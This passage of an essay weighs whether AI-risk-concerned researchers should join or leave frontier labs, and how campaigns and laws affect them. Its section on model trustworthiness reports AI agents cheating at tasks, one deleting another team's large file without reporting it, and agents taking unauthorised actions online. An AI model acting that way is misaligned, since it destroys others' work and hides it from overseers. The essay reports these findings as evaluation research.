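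Junior technical jobs also make up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring than before, and its managers increasingly want judgement and the ability to work independently, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). By August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The earlier argument for keeping concerned researchers as checkers therefore already applies at Anthropic.

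### Whether the models got worse

A recent test is evidence against the idea that losing safety staff makes a lab's models less trustworthy. If it did, OpenAI's models should now behave worse than Anthropic's, because OpenAI lost about half of its long-term safety researchers in 2024 and Anthropic hired one of their leaders. The test is part of the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, and it measures how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

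The results below come from Gray Swan and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the test.

| Model | Company | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
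| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs at the centre of the departures, produced the seven models that cheated least. Both may have inherited good methods from the same group of safety researchers, since a method stays with a lab after its inventor leaves. Leike, for example, helped to invent the human-feedback training that OpenAI still had when he resigned. But GPT-6.2 came more than two years after his resignation, which gave OpenAI plenty of time to hire other people and develop other methods.

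How the two labs rank also depends on the test. In July the British government's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs on its cybersecurity tests and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Real incidents don't give a clear ranking either. The attack on Hugging Face was more serious than anything Anthropic's models had done, but Benton, who had just left Anthropic's safety team, attributed that partly to luck. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents using either company's models took unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation.

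Google's results are the best reason not to judge a lab's staff by how its models behave. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, although Google made both. The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is tiny by comparison, and almost any change in training could account for it. Labs also have a commercial reason to stop agents from cheating, because customers won't pay for work that only looks finished. Even managers who never think about extinction would therefore want their models to cheat rarely.

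Cheating by AI models matters for safety. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. But staff departures are more likely to affect how much computing power safety researchers get, or whether managers delay a release when those researchers ask. The 2024 dispute at OpenAI was about such decisions, and the public learned of it mainly because people resigned.

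## Deciding whether to join, stay at or leave a frontier lab

A concerned researcher with an offer from a frontier lab will get contradictory advice from people who agree with her about the danger. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks helped to make modern AI possible, published an open letter asking concerned researchers to leave the labs. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had explained why he was leaving the funder Open Philanthropy to join Anthropic. Both think no company is ready to build superintelligence safely.

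### Bengio's letter and Carlsmith's essay

Bengio (2026) writes to the researchers he trained and to those who learned from his work. He admits that he played down warnings about AI for a long time because he wanted to keep doing research he loved. He argues that the companies' safety efforts aren't slowing the race enough, partly because they sometimes conflict with making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the two usual reasons for racing, that China must not get there first and that only one's own company will use the technology morally. He also doubts that governments will regulate in time. He concludes that if safety really comes first for you, "it is time for you to leave".

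Bengio says he isn't judging those who stay, and he grants that they have far more information and resources than the public. His letter is therefore gentler than the stigma that Miller wants, but it would have the same selection effect. If it persuades the people who put safety first, they will leave the labs and everyone else will stay. The letter's best defence is that Bengio offers those who leave another place to work on safety. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to it.

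The most basic objection to joining Anthropic that Carlsmith's essay considers is that the company does more harm than good by speeding up the race. He thinks the balance is probably positive, because a company at the frontier can study dangerous models, publish what it finds and support sensible regulation. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he is less certain than he would like. He also says the answer wouldn't settle his own choice, because a particular job can do good inside a harmful company, even though an employee by default strengthens whatever her employer is doing. That seems right, and it also means that some jobs at a beneficial company can be harmful.

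Others object that the main task is to restrain the labs, which is easier from outside because the companies have strong reasons to resist. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, but argues that a pause mostly buys time, which somebody has to use to learn how to make these systems safe. He is less comfortable with the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI, which encourages groupthink and leaves them all exposed to one company's mistakes. He accepts that he is making this worse. His justification, which few other applicants could give, is that his job of helping to design Claude's character and values is much better done at Anthropic than anywhere else.

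He prepared most carefully for the risk that the company would restrict what he could say. Before starting, he agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval for anything he wrote about his work there, but could publish freely on other subjects if he made clear he spoke for himself. If he ends up writing less than he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

Judgement is harder to protect. Carlsmith expects his colleagues' opinions to influence him, and he accepted shares in the company. Readers pressed him on the shares because someone who helps decide how a model should behave might lose a fortune by concluding that it is unsafe. One Anthropic employee replied that the value of the shares hardly ever came to mind in internal arguments. Another reader pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them. Carlsmith is keeping the shares, partly to give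 money away and partly for his own security and a possible family, but says he may change his mind.

His last worry is that joining looks like an endorsement, so he published his reservations. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, thinks Anthropic could play an important part in that, and says a wiser world wouldn't allow any company to try to build it. Publishing reservations works for a well-known essayist, but hardly anyone will read those of an unknown engineer, and her friends will still notice where she went to work.

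Carlsmith and Bengio disagree most sharply about whether someone else will build superintelligence anyway. Carlsmith thinks the benefits alone don't justify the risk, so a company could justify trying to build it only by arguing that others will if it doesn't. Bengio rejects this argument. The older chemist made the same one to George, but about an individual rather than a company.

### Would a slower lab help its rivals?

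Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, defended Carlsmith's side of this in an interview with Rob Wiblin that July. He disagrees with the many people who fear AI and see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every lab would rather go slowly but none dares to. He thinks too many competitors don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. If Anthropic announced that it was slowing down, he says, its rivals would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and would find it easier to recruit people who want to be at the frontier.

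He then imagines that everybody who shares his fears stays away from AI companies. He expects progress would slow only slightly, since those who remained would take the investment and a lot of the talent, and he thinks the world would be worse off.

The earlier formula shows what Karnofsky has to assume. Here the invented lab stands for the whole industry, with e at 0.5 and a starting risk of 0.85, as before. If all the concerned researchers leave for good, the risk equals the speed of research, so their departure helps only if the industry stays more than 15% slower. A "slight" slowdown presumably means less than that, in which case Karnofsky is right. But if concerned staff make no difference to safety, any slowdown would reduce the risk. His conclusion therefore depends on people like him making the labs a good deal safer. He isn't well placed to judge whether they do, because his wife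 is Anthropic's president and one of its founders, which gives him a large financial stake that he openly acknowledges.

Some later evidence also counts against Karnofsky. The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* describes the trap he said did not exist, in which each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and the start-up Thinking Machines. More of Anthropic's competitors seem to want the option of slowing down than Karnofsky supposed. Even so, one well-funded rival with no wish to slow down would be enough for his point about recruiting to hold.

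The recruiting argument concerns companies, and one engineer's resignation makes little difference to a rival lab. But the argument affects her indirectly, because if her employer believes it would lose talent by slowing down, it has a reason to refuse when she asks for a delay.

Amodei thinks recruiting can also make labs more careful, so he asks new hires to tell rival labs why they turned them down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that if the reason was a responsible practice at Anthropic, the rivals become more interested in that practice "almost without fail". This is a chief executive's account of his own success, but it doesn't contradict Karnofsky's account, because labs want both people who are keen to win and people who are keen to be careful. A researcher with two offers may have more influence in the week she turns one down than in her first year at the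 other lab, so she should at least tell the lab she rejects why.

### The case against safety jobs at labs

Some critics think that a concerned researcher shouldn't take any job at a frontier lab, even in safety. One campaigner complained to 80,000 Hours, the careers charity, about the OpenAI and Anthropic vacancies on its list of jobs that could help with the world's most pressing problems. Some were easy to criticise, such as IT support and software jobs that help a lab sell its products. The charity removed one, a software post that had come to look more like capabilities work, and kept most of the others.

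The campaigner's harder claim was that real safety research is close to ceremonial and mostly improves the lab's image, because researchers can't keep up with how fast labs scale up their models. Someone replied that this was far from obvious, and that even a powerless insider could keep a record of the objections that managers ignored. The campaigner wasn't persuaded, arguing that competition usually decides which way a company's internal politics change, and that insiders who wait for an unmistakable sign of extinction risk will act too late.

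Events at OpenAI in 2026 give some support to each side. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe the work they did there before the company fired them that autumn. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluation group, during the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Jasmine Wang coined the term "pacing", which the July letter made popular. Mikita Balesni was trying to get several companies to promise not to build models whose reasoning nobody can monitor. This work had substance, and an outsider could have done little of it.

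The three say that they acted within the company's norms at the time, and that OpenAI was still working out its rules on outside contact during the investigation. They deny leaking to the press. OpenAI denies that it fired them for their safety warnings, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). The company also answered their letter with an internal memo and a public statement, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Outsiders can't tell who is right about their conduct. Whichever account is true, insiders with real influence can lose it suddenly, and staff who don't know which behaviour got three colleagues fired will probably be more cautious with METR from now on.

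Outsiders are gaining access that only staff used to have. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who get much the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised something similar in September, but Korbak and colleagues fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal as an excuse to back out. If the companies keep these promises, a researcher can test frontier models from METR, as Benton now does, without owning shares in the company she is checking. Insiders would still be better placed to change how a lab trains its models and to argue with managers before a decision is made.

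### What followed from *Pacing the Frontier*

The July letter is the best example of what staff can do together without resigning. It appeared a week after OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak and colleagues counted 394 signatories who worked at OpenAI.

The letter was a request to the American government, but the companies responded first. OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to pace the rate of progress, in a statement reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September Amodei used the letter's language in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and called for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and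 then for an attempt at global coordination. By the end of November he had also outlined legislation and revealed that Anthropic had delayed some training, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

The government did much less. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although the White House set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting incidents.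 So the letter's signatories got little of the international effort they had asked for, while the companies took several steps the letter hadn't requested.

We can't easily tell how much the letter contributed to those steps. Amodei doesn't list it among his reasons for wanting to slow down, which are the growing ability of AI to build its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. It can't have put much pressure on him, since he had signed it himself, as had OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen. But it did show that hundreds of employees at one lab could call publicly for a slower pace, and Korbak and colleagues don't suggest that anybody lost a job for signing. The signatures also mattered because these people still worked at the labs. Researchers who resign can speak more freely, but they can no longer sign such a letter as employees.

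### Six questions, in order

Most of these arguments are about companies, but a researcher has to choose a job. It helps to answer the questions below in order, because a clear answer to one of the first three is often enough to decide.

1. **What does the role do?** The job title won't tell her. She should ask what she would be working on in a typical week, and whether the next model would arrive sooner because of it.
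2. **Who would do it otherwise?** She needs to think about the industry as well as the lab. If the lab would hire her substitute from a rival, then the rival has a vacancy.
3. **What influence does it carry?** A recruiter will say that everyone's voice matters. It is more useful to ask when somebody in this job last delayed a release, and who can overrule them.
4. **What may she say in public?** Carlsmith settled this before he started, whereas the three at OpenAI relied partly on unwritten norms. She should get the rules in writing, including which outside evaluators she may talk to. Whistleblower law may protect her if she reports wrongdoing, but it won't cover every disagreement.
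5. **How much money would she lose by resigning?** The figure should include shares she hasn't yet received. Carlsmith plans to keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave, which is sensible for anyone in his position.
6. **What event would make her resign?** She should write it down before she starts and give a copy to a friend outside the company.

People who join or stay at a frontier lab can easily choose a poor test for when to leave. Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, once said he would want no part in building an AI that could do unlimited harm and was showing concrete signs of wanting to, but a lab may never face such a clear case. When nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, he would decide by asking what a pause would achieve, and someone who wants to stay can always answer "not much". A better test is a smaller event that they are sure to notice, such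 as the lab abandoning a particular written commitment.

### A pretraining engineer

Suppose Irene, who is concerned about extinction, has an offer to join a pretraining team as an ordinary engineer. Her work would make the next model arrive sooner, so the job is plainly capabilities research. If she declined, the lab could hire someone else within weeks, probably from a rival. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the industry as a whole would still end up with an equally good engineer in her place, so that she adds 40% of the harm the job does. An earlier illustration put each researcher's share of the danger at 8,200 expected deaths, and 40% of that is 3,280. The 8,200 is invented, but even if it were a thousand times too high, she would still add about three expected deaths. Unless she thinks getting AI slightly sooner would save more people than that, she shouldn't take the job on its own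 merits.

Influence over the lab might justify joining, but a new engineer on a large team has no say over releases. She could talk to her colleagues and sign letters. She might also hope to help keep a careful lab ahead of a reckless one, which is Karnofsky's reason for wanting Anthropic to compete. That would justify joining only if the lab were much safer than its rivals and her own work affected which of them leads, and one ordinary engineer's work is very unlikely to affect that.

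The money makes it dangerous for Irene to join and see how things go. Suppose the lab offers her $300,000 a year in salary and $2.8 million in shares, which she receives in equal annual parts over four years. If she resigns after the first year, she gives up $2.1 million in shares. She may intend to leave when things get bad, but the prospect of losing that money will give her a motive to think that they aren't bad yet. She should decline, or ask whether the lab has a job in which she could make its models safer.

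If she already works there, by the same reasoning she should leave or change teams before the next big training run. She could say publicly why she left, as Coxon did. A senior pretraining researcher has a harder choice because she may be able to persuade managers to delay a run, but she also speeds up the work more than almost anyone else. She should stay only if she can point to something the lab did differently because of her.

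### A safety evaluator

Martin already works at a lab, where he tests models for dangerous behaviour before release. His aim is safety, but a clean report also helps the company release the model. Plenty of people could run the same tests, but some would be quicker to accept an ambiguous result. Suppose he has a 10% chance each year of catching a serious fault that his replacement would miss, and managers act on half of such warnings. Staying then gives him a 5% chance each year of preventing a harmful release.

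He could do similar work for an outside evaluator. If slightly reduced access there cut his chance of catching the fault to 8%, the lab would have to act on 62.5% of his warnings for him to do as much good. It might well, because managers can't dismiss or promote an outsider. But if the lab restricted outsiders' access and his chance fell to 2%, he would do less good than in his current job even if managers acted on every warning. So the choice depends largely on whether the labs keep their promises to embedded evaluators. While that is in doubt, Martin has a good reason to stay where he is.

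He should be stricter than Irene about money, because his job is to judge whether a valuable product is safe. He could ask for his pay in cash, or make a binding pledge to give his shares to charity. One Anthropic employee has pledged half of theirs. Pledging shares removes his private gain from them, but he may still want them to rise so that he has more to give away. He also needs written permission for his contacts with outside evaluators, since his work may depend on them as much as Korbak's did.

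Martin might decide to resign if managers released a model over his written objection without giving a reason, or if they told him to withhold a finding from the embedded evaluators. He should also set a date, perhaps a year away, to count the decisions his tests have changed. If there are none, the critics are right about his job, and he would be more useful at METR or LawZero.

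## Choosing whom to criticise and how harshly

Campaigners may want Irene, the pretraining engineer, to turn down her job and Martin, the safety evaluator, to keep his. If they condemn everyone at the lab, they put the same pressure on both, and Martin will probably feel it more. They could instead criticise a particular decision, the executives who made it or the company as a whole.

### Four targets

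| Target | What criticism could change | Whom it could drive away |
|---|---|---|
| A particular act, such as a release or a broken promise | That decision, and similar ones at rival labs | Hardly anyone |
| Company leaders | Strategy, lobbying and how frankly the company describes the danger | Executives who might have listened, and staff loyal to them |
| A whole company | Its recruitment, sales and standing with legislators | Concerned staff and applicants, often to a rival |
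| Everyone who works there | How many people will do the work at all | Concerned researchers first, including safety staff |

Criticism of particular acts has the best record. In 2024 critics attacked OpenAI for severance agreements that stopped former staff from speaking ill of it. OpenAI dropped the terms, and Anthropic, which had used similar ones, backed off too. Google's staff also succeeded when they objected to a single contract, Project Maven. Nobody had to decide whether the companies' engineers were wicked, and the change in severance terms made it easier for people who left later to speak. But a lab can concede a clause or a contract and keep training bigger models, so this approach will frustrate anyone who objects to the training itself.

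Executives decide when to train a model, what to lobby for and what to tell the public. One commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that condemnation works badly where people don't already share the norm behind it. There is a strong norm against playing down the danger of something you are building, but not against speeding up a technology you expect to do good. By that standard, some leaders deserve condemnation and most of their engineers don't. Another commenter replied that norms often change because a few people start enforcing better ones, as when someone refuses to do business with liars in a place where lying is normal. That example doesn't quite fit AI research, because even habitual liars dislike being lied to, whereas many AI engineers are proud of their work.

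A historical example also supports criticising leaders rather than the people who work under them. The suffragette Lady Constance Lytton went to prison for her cause, yet she wrote of policemen and prison guards as good people and blamed the leaders. This gave the guards no reason to hate the movement.

### "Responsible for" or "associated with"

Miller spoke about AI at the 2025 National Conservatism conference, a gathering of the American right, and posted his talk online. Underneath it, he argued that if campaigners can't take away AI developers' fortunes, they can at least make their jobs less prestigious. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed that people "responsible" for building AGI should face stigma, regulation and financial pressure. But he thought Miller wanted to extend the stigma to people merely "associated with" it, which might include those working on self-driving cars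 or even those trying to stop AGI. He admitted that the public will never know exactly who causes what, but said campaigners can help direct its anger at the right people.

Miller largely accepted this. He had nothing against self-driving cars or smarter matchmaking apps, and he wished there were better words to distinguish people who make such things from "those trying to build a Sand God".

They agreed readily because they were discussing easy cases. *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* deals with a harder one, a safety researcher at a frontier lab. EAs are effective altruists, who belong to a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many of them work on AI. The author had overheard someone at a party teasing a friend for "selling out" to a lab, and wanted to stop the habit before it spread. The post advises people to criticise organisations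 but not to comment on an individual's career unless that person asks for an opinion. The author argued that outsiders can't see why someone took a job, and that unsolicited advice is seldom well received.

Many readers took this as a defence of capabilities researchers. The author had to cross out the phrase "AI capabilities people" and explain that it meant people doing safety work at the labs. In the comments, the author added that it seems wrong to choose capabilities research when you could work almost anywhere else in technology.

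Even after the correction, several readers disagreed. One pointed out that the same arguments would protect someone who advertises cigarettes. The same reader thought that anyone who had suspicions about FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 after taking its customers' money, could have done a lot of good by confronting individual employees. Another compared the advice to keeping quiet when someone plans to drive home drunk. A third doubted the distinction, since a lab can call a job "safety" and then have the person make its products more profitable.

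These readers are right that friends should be able to say what they think. But the author, who worked on software for charitable giving, also described another party where someone "lambasted" them for saying they worked on AI. If people who know the field well can make that mistake, people in a mass campaign will make it often. It would help to ask whether the next model would arrive later without the person's work. The answer is yes for Irene and mostly no for Martin.

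### The argument over ostracism

Supporters of ostracism argue that a movement that admires people for doing good should think less of them for doing great harm. One effective altruist complained of meeting capabilities researchers at every party and having to treat their job as normal, although nobody there would be so relaxed about a lobbyist for nuclear weapons. Researchers who go to these parties presumably care what effective altruists think of them, even if most people don't.

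Opponents reply that the critics are too few for stigma to work. One of Miller's readers compared them with vegetarians. In parts of India where most people already think eating meat is wrong, social punishment seems to deter meat-eaters. Where hardly anyone thinks so, calling meat-eaters evil makes onlookers decide who the villain is, and they may well choose the vegetarian. Opponents conclude that a small movement should use its credibility to win people over.

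Miller answered that the critics are already a majority and don't know it. His reader had seen a survey in which 55% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and only 12% disagreed. The result puzzled the reader, who still opposed stigma because the public looks to AI scientists and even company bosses to learn whether the danger is real. Critics who make enemies of them could lose the people best placed to confirm it. I also think the survey doesn't establish Miller's claim, because people can want governments to reduce a risk without despising the engineers who create it.

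Another worry is that people under attack will unite against their critics. Nolan reported in September that senior Anthropic staff had instead publicly backed one, Coxon. But Coxon was their colleague, and he criticised what the companies were doing. They might have been less generous to a stranger who called them evil.

Ostracism also ends conversations. Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks it is worth doing anyway. In a farewell post to effective altruists, she wrote that she had been a hypocrite for telling people they were deluded to think they could change AI companies from within, while she tried to change their movement from within. She thought many of them had been fools to trust OpenAI and then Anthropic. She believed only outside regulation would work, so she would stop being polite to people at the labs and focus on the public. She would not be friends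 with anyone who worked at a lab, though they could still contact her if they had something to expose or needed help leaving.

Her account of the labs' history is fair enough. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, and Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment to pause. If she is right that only regulation matters, she also loses little by offending engineers, because she needs voters. But many of the people her post criticised agreed with her. One reader had just given PauseAI $30,000, partly because of her earlier writing. Another cited a survey of the forum's users in which 60% supported some kind of ban or pause: 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26% wanted a pause now and 21% wanted one once some threshold was reached. A third reader didn't agree with her overall but thought she might turn out to be right, and blamed conformity and fear of social risk for the lack of open opposition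 to lab jobs.

Seth Baum's *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017) distinguishes extrinsic measures, which use rules or incentives to push AI researchers towards safe designs even if they don't want to build them, from intrinsic measures, which make them want to. Baum thinks the success of extrinsic measures can depend on researchers' own motives. Shame is extrinsic when a researcher changes jobs to keep her friends but still thinks her critics are wrong, and she may go back once the criticism stops. If the criticism persuades her, the change is much more likely to last. The lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for outside limits on their own industry because they were worried themselves. Critics who refuse to speak to such people will find it hard to persuade more of them.

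Critics can choose a response between friendliness and ostracism. One supporter of shunning suggested that someone who takes a capabilities job "to learn skills for safety" should get the benefit of the doubt only after committing to something specific they will do later. Someone who had argued for charity towards capabilities researchers wrote four years afterwards that the complaint about parties had been closer to the truth than his own position. But he thought both sides should first have asked whether anyone could tell capabilities research from safety research well enough to know whom to ostracise.

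### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of well-known people published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accuse the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, said in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it was joining a coalition. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that the centre had led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed the statement.

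*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre's specific charges include dropping the commitment to pause, lobbying to weaken safety bills and presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Miller, Elmore and Soares also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the rival lab xAI.

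Such a broad list gets attention, but the people on it could never agree on what Anthropic should do instead. They ask readers to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power" without proposing a rule or deadline it could meet. An Anthropic engineer who fears extinction may also wonder why she should take advice from people who want AI sooner.

The choice of company is harder to judge. The organisers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but single it out because it alone presents itself as a safety company. Scott Alexander had warned that criticism would fall on the labs most sensitive to it, and other labs might conclude that they should talk less about safety. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company had already told investors its views on safety could make it a political target. On the other hand,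 false reassurance is dangerous if legislators rely on it. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", and the statement makes that easier to believe. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) makes a related complaint about the movement that supplied many of Anthropic's early staff.

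Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the statement directly. In September it had responded to Coxon by claiming "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Ten days after the statement, its spokesperson gave Nolan a general defence of its "race to the top on safety".

There has been little visible effect so far. AFP's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026) reports that about a hundred people protested outside Anthropic's offices on the day of the flotation, and that Coxon spoke to them. A Chinese report on the share sale, 凤凰网's *全球史上最大IPO今晚敲钟！诺奖图灵奖得主联名反对* (2026), says that investors had asked for nearly seven times the shares on offer, which let Anthropic charge $83 each instead of the $70 to $78 it first planned. But the statement appeared on the day Anthropic fixed the price, too late to affect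 most of those orders. Anthropic's value later fell to nearer $1 trillion, by Nolan's account, but we can't credit the statement with that either. Anthropic's prospectus had already warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

No employee is known to have resigned over the statement, and Anthropic has announced no change of policy in response. Amodei's proposals for legislation that month continued an argument he had begun in September. If the statement has an effect, it will probably be on recruitment, but it is too soon to tell after less than three weeks. A concerned graduate who rejects Anthropic because of the statement might also join OpenAI instead.

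### When leaving pays too well

Campaigners might consider paying people to quit capabilities research. In the comments on Soares's *Request*, one reader suggested that safety organisations should hire as many people as possible, just to keep them out of capabilities work. Another warned that this would encourage people to go into capabilities in order to be paid to stop, and said that conversations in the field had made this seem a real danger.

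Suppose a fund offers $200,000 to every researcher who quits, and 100 accept, for a total of $20 million. If 40 of them would have left anyway, the fund has removed 60 people. If 70 graduates then take capabilities jobs in the hope of a similar offer, the field is ten people larger than it would have been without the fund.

The reader who made the suggestion proposed setting safety salaries slightly below what people could earn elsewhere, and doubted that many people good enough to do the work would need such a trick. That doubt is probably justified at the frontier labs, since someone earning £2 million a year would not have taken the job to get a $200,000 cheque. The danger is greater with junior staff and smaller companies. A fund could reduce it by paying only people who already had their jobs when it announced the scheme, though later job applicants might still hope for a second round.

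Attention can have the same effect as money. Coxon's resignation post reached far more people than he could have expected if he had never worked at a lab. A young researcher who wants people to listen to her about AI safety could reasonably decide to join a lab first. Miller's offer to welcome back whistleblowers makes joining a little more attractive. Campaigners still need to welcome people who leave, but they could also give more of a platform to people who turned down lab jobs.

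### Threats and violence

In April 2026 someone threw an incendiary device at Sam Altman's house. Prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he has pleaded not guilty. Officers found a manifesto calling for the killing of AI chief executives and investors, according to *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, Wall Street Journal, 2026).

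Five days after the attack, a man carrying an envelope with a senior executive's name on it followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby. He told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The incident ended without violence or an arrest. That month, a man who had applied to Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened to skin its employees' children. San Francisco police have responded to several threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies are spending millions of dollars to protect their executives, according to Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026).

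All this happened before Coxon resigned and before the November statement, so neither can have caused it. We also can't tell from a manifesto which arguments moved its author, or whether he would have been violent anyway. But if campaigners tell millions of people that a few named individuals are evil and are about to kill everyone's children, somebody may decide that killing those individuals is self-defence, even if most people who hear it do not.

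Violence would be wrong even if it slowed AI down, which it probably wouldn't. Ellis and colleagues found executives reconsidering their security and how they talk to the public, which suggests they will be harder to reach. Frightened employees have good reason to avoid even peaceful critics. Violence would also frighten both Irene and Martin, since they work in the same building.

The main drawback of aiming at leaders is that it may lead to violence against them. Campaigners can reduce this danger by criticising executives' decisions, staying away from their homes and families, and condemning violence before anyone asks them to. They can still say plainly that the work might kill everyone.

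### Signs that a campaign is backfiring

Campaigners should choose their warning signs before they start, because people who have spent a year calling others wicked will not be eager to notice that it isn't working. These are worth watching:

- **Most of the people leaving are concerned researchers.** In the invented lab they were 30% of the staff but 77% of those who left. Among the first 20 leavers there would be about 15 of them, where an even loss would give six. This is bad news if the lab is also refilling their posts.
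- **Leavers go to other frontier labs.** The campaign is then moving capabilities research around.
- **Lab staff stop talking to critics.** The number of signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* gives a baseline. If a similar letter drew far fewer after a year of condemnation, fear or resentment might be the reason.
- **The wrong people report abuse.** Complaints from safety evaluators, or from engineers who work on self-driving cars, mean that the public has stopped distinguishing "responsible" from "associated".
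- **The public starts to dislike the campaigners.** Polls should ask about them as well as about the labs, before the campaign and every few months during it.
- **Applicants treat a lab job as a step towards leaving one.** Funders can ask people who want exit payments when they joined and why.
- **Threats appear in the campaign's own channels.** One is enough. The organisers should tell the police, warn the person threatened and stop naming individuals until they know how it happened.

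## Choosing laws: rules for companies, penalties for individuals and protection for staff

A law binds even people who don't care about stigma. If Congress made every frontier lab slow down, engineers who dismiss the risk of extinction would have to slow down with everyone else, and concerned staff would not need to resign. In the invented lab, stigma had to slow research by about 6% just to offset the loss of the concerned staff it drove out. A law that slowed the lab by 6% and left its staff alone would cut the risk from 0.85 to about 0.80.

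Not every law has this advantage. Some penalties would put off concerned researchers much as stigma does, and several rules legislators are considering would be hard to enforce unless someone inside the lab were willing to report a breach.

### Penalties on individuals

Suppose a law makes each researcher pay $1 million if a model she worked on causes a disaster. Irene, the pretraining engineer, thinks there is a 10% chance of that, so she expects to lose $100,000 by taking the job. A colleague who thinks the chance is 0.1% expects to lose $1,000, and takes the job. Because the expected penalty depends on each researcher's own estimate of the danger, the law deters the people who take the danger seriously.

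A fine for a clearly defined act doesn't have this flaw. If the law forbids anyone from starting a training run above a stated size without permission, Irene and her colleague face the same chance of being caught and the same fine, whatever they believe about extinction.

The difference matters more when the penalty is prison. If an evaluator could go to jail for approving a model that later did harm, Martin would have good reason to stop signing reports, and the lab would look for somebody more confident. Legislators who want criminal penalties should aim them at executives who order a prohibited run, hide one or lie to inspectors. A careful person can be sure of avoiding these acts. Prosecuting ordinary engineers would add little, since they can't start a huge training run unless a manager gives them the chips.

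Companies' beliefs matter too when the penalty depends on harm. A lab whose executives expect a disaster will set aside more for lawsuits than one whose executives don't. Compulsory insurance would reduce this problem, because an insurer would set the premium by its own estimate of the danger.

### What each tool does

| Tool | What triggers it | Who pays | Research or consequences? | How a lab could evade it |
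|---|---|---|---|---|
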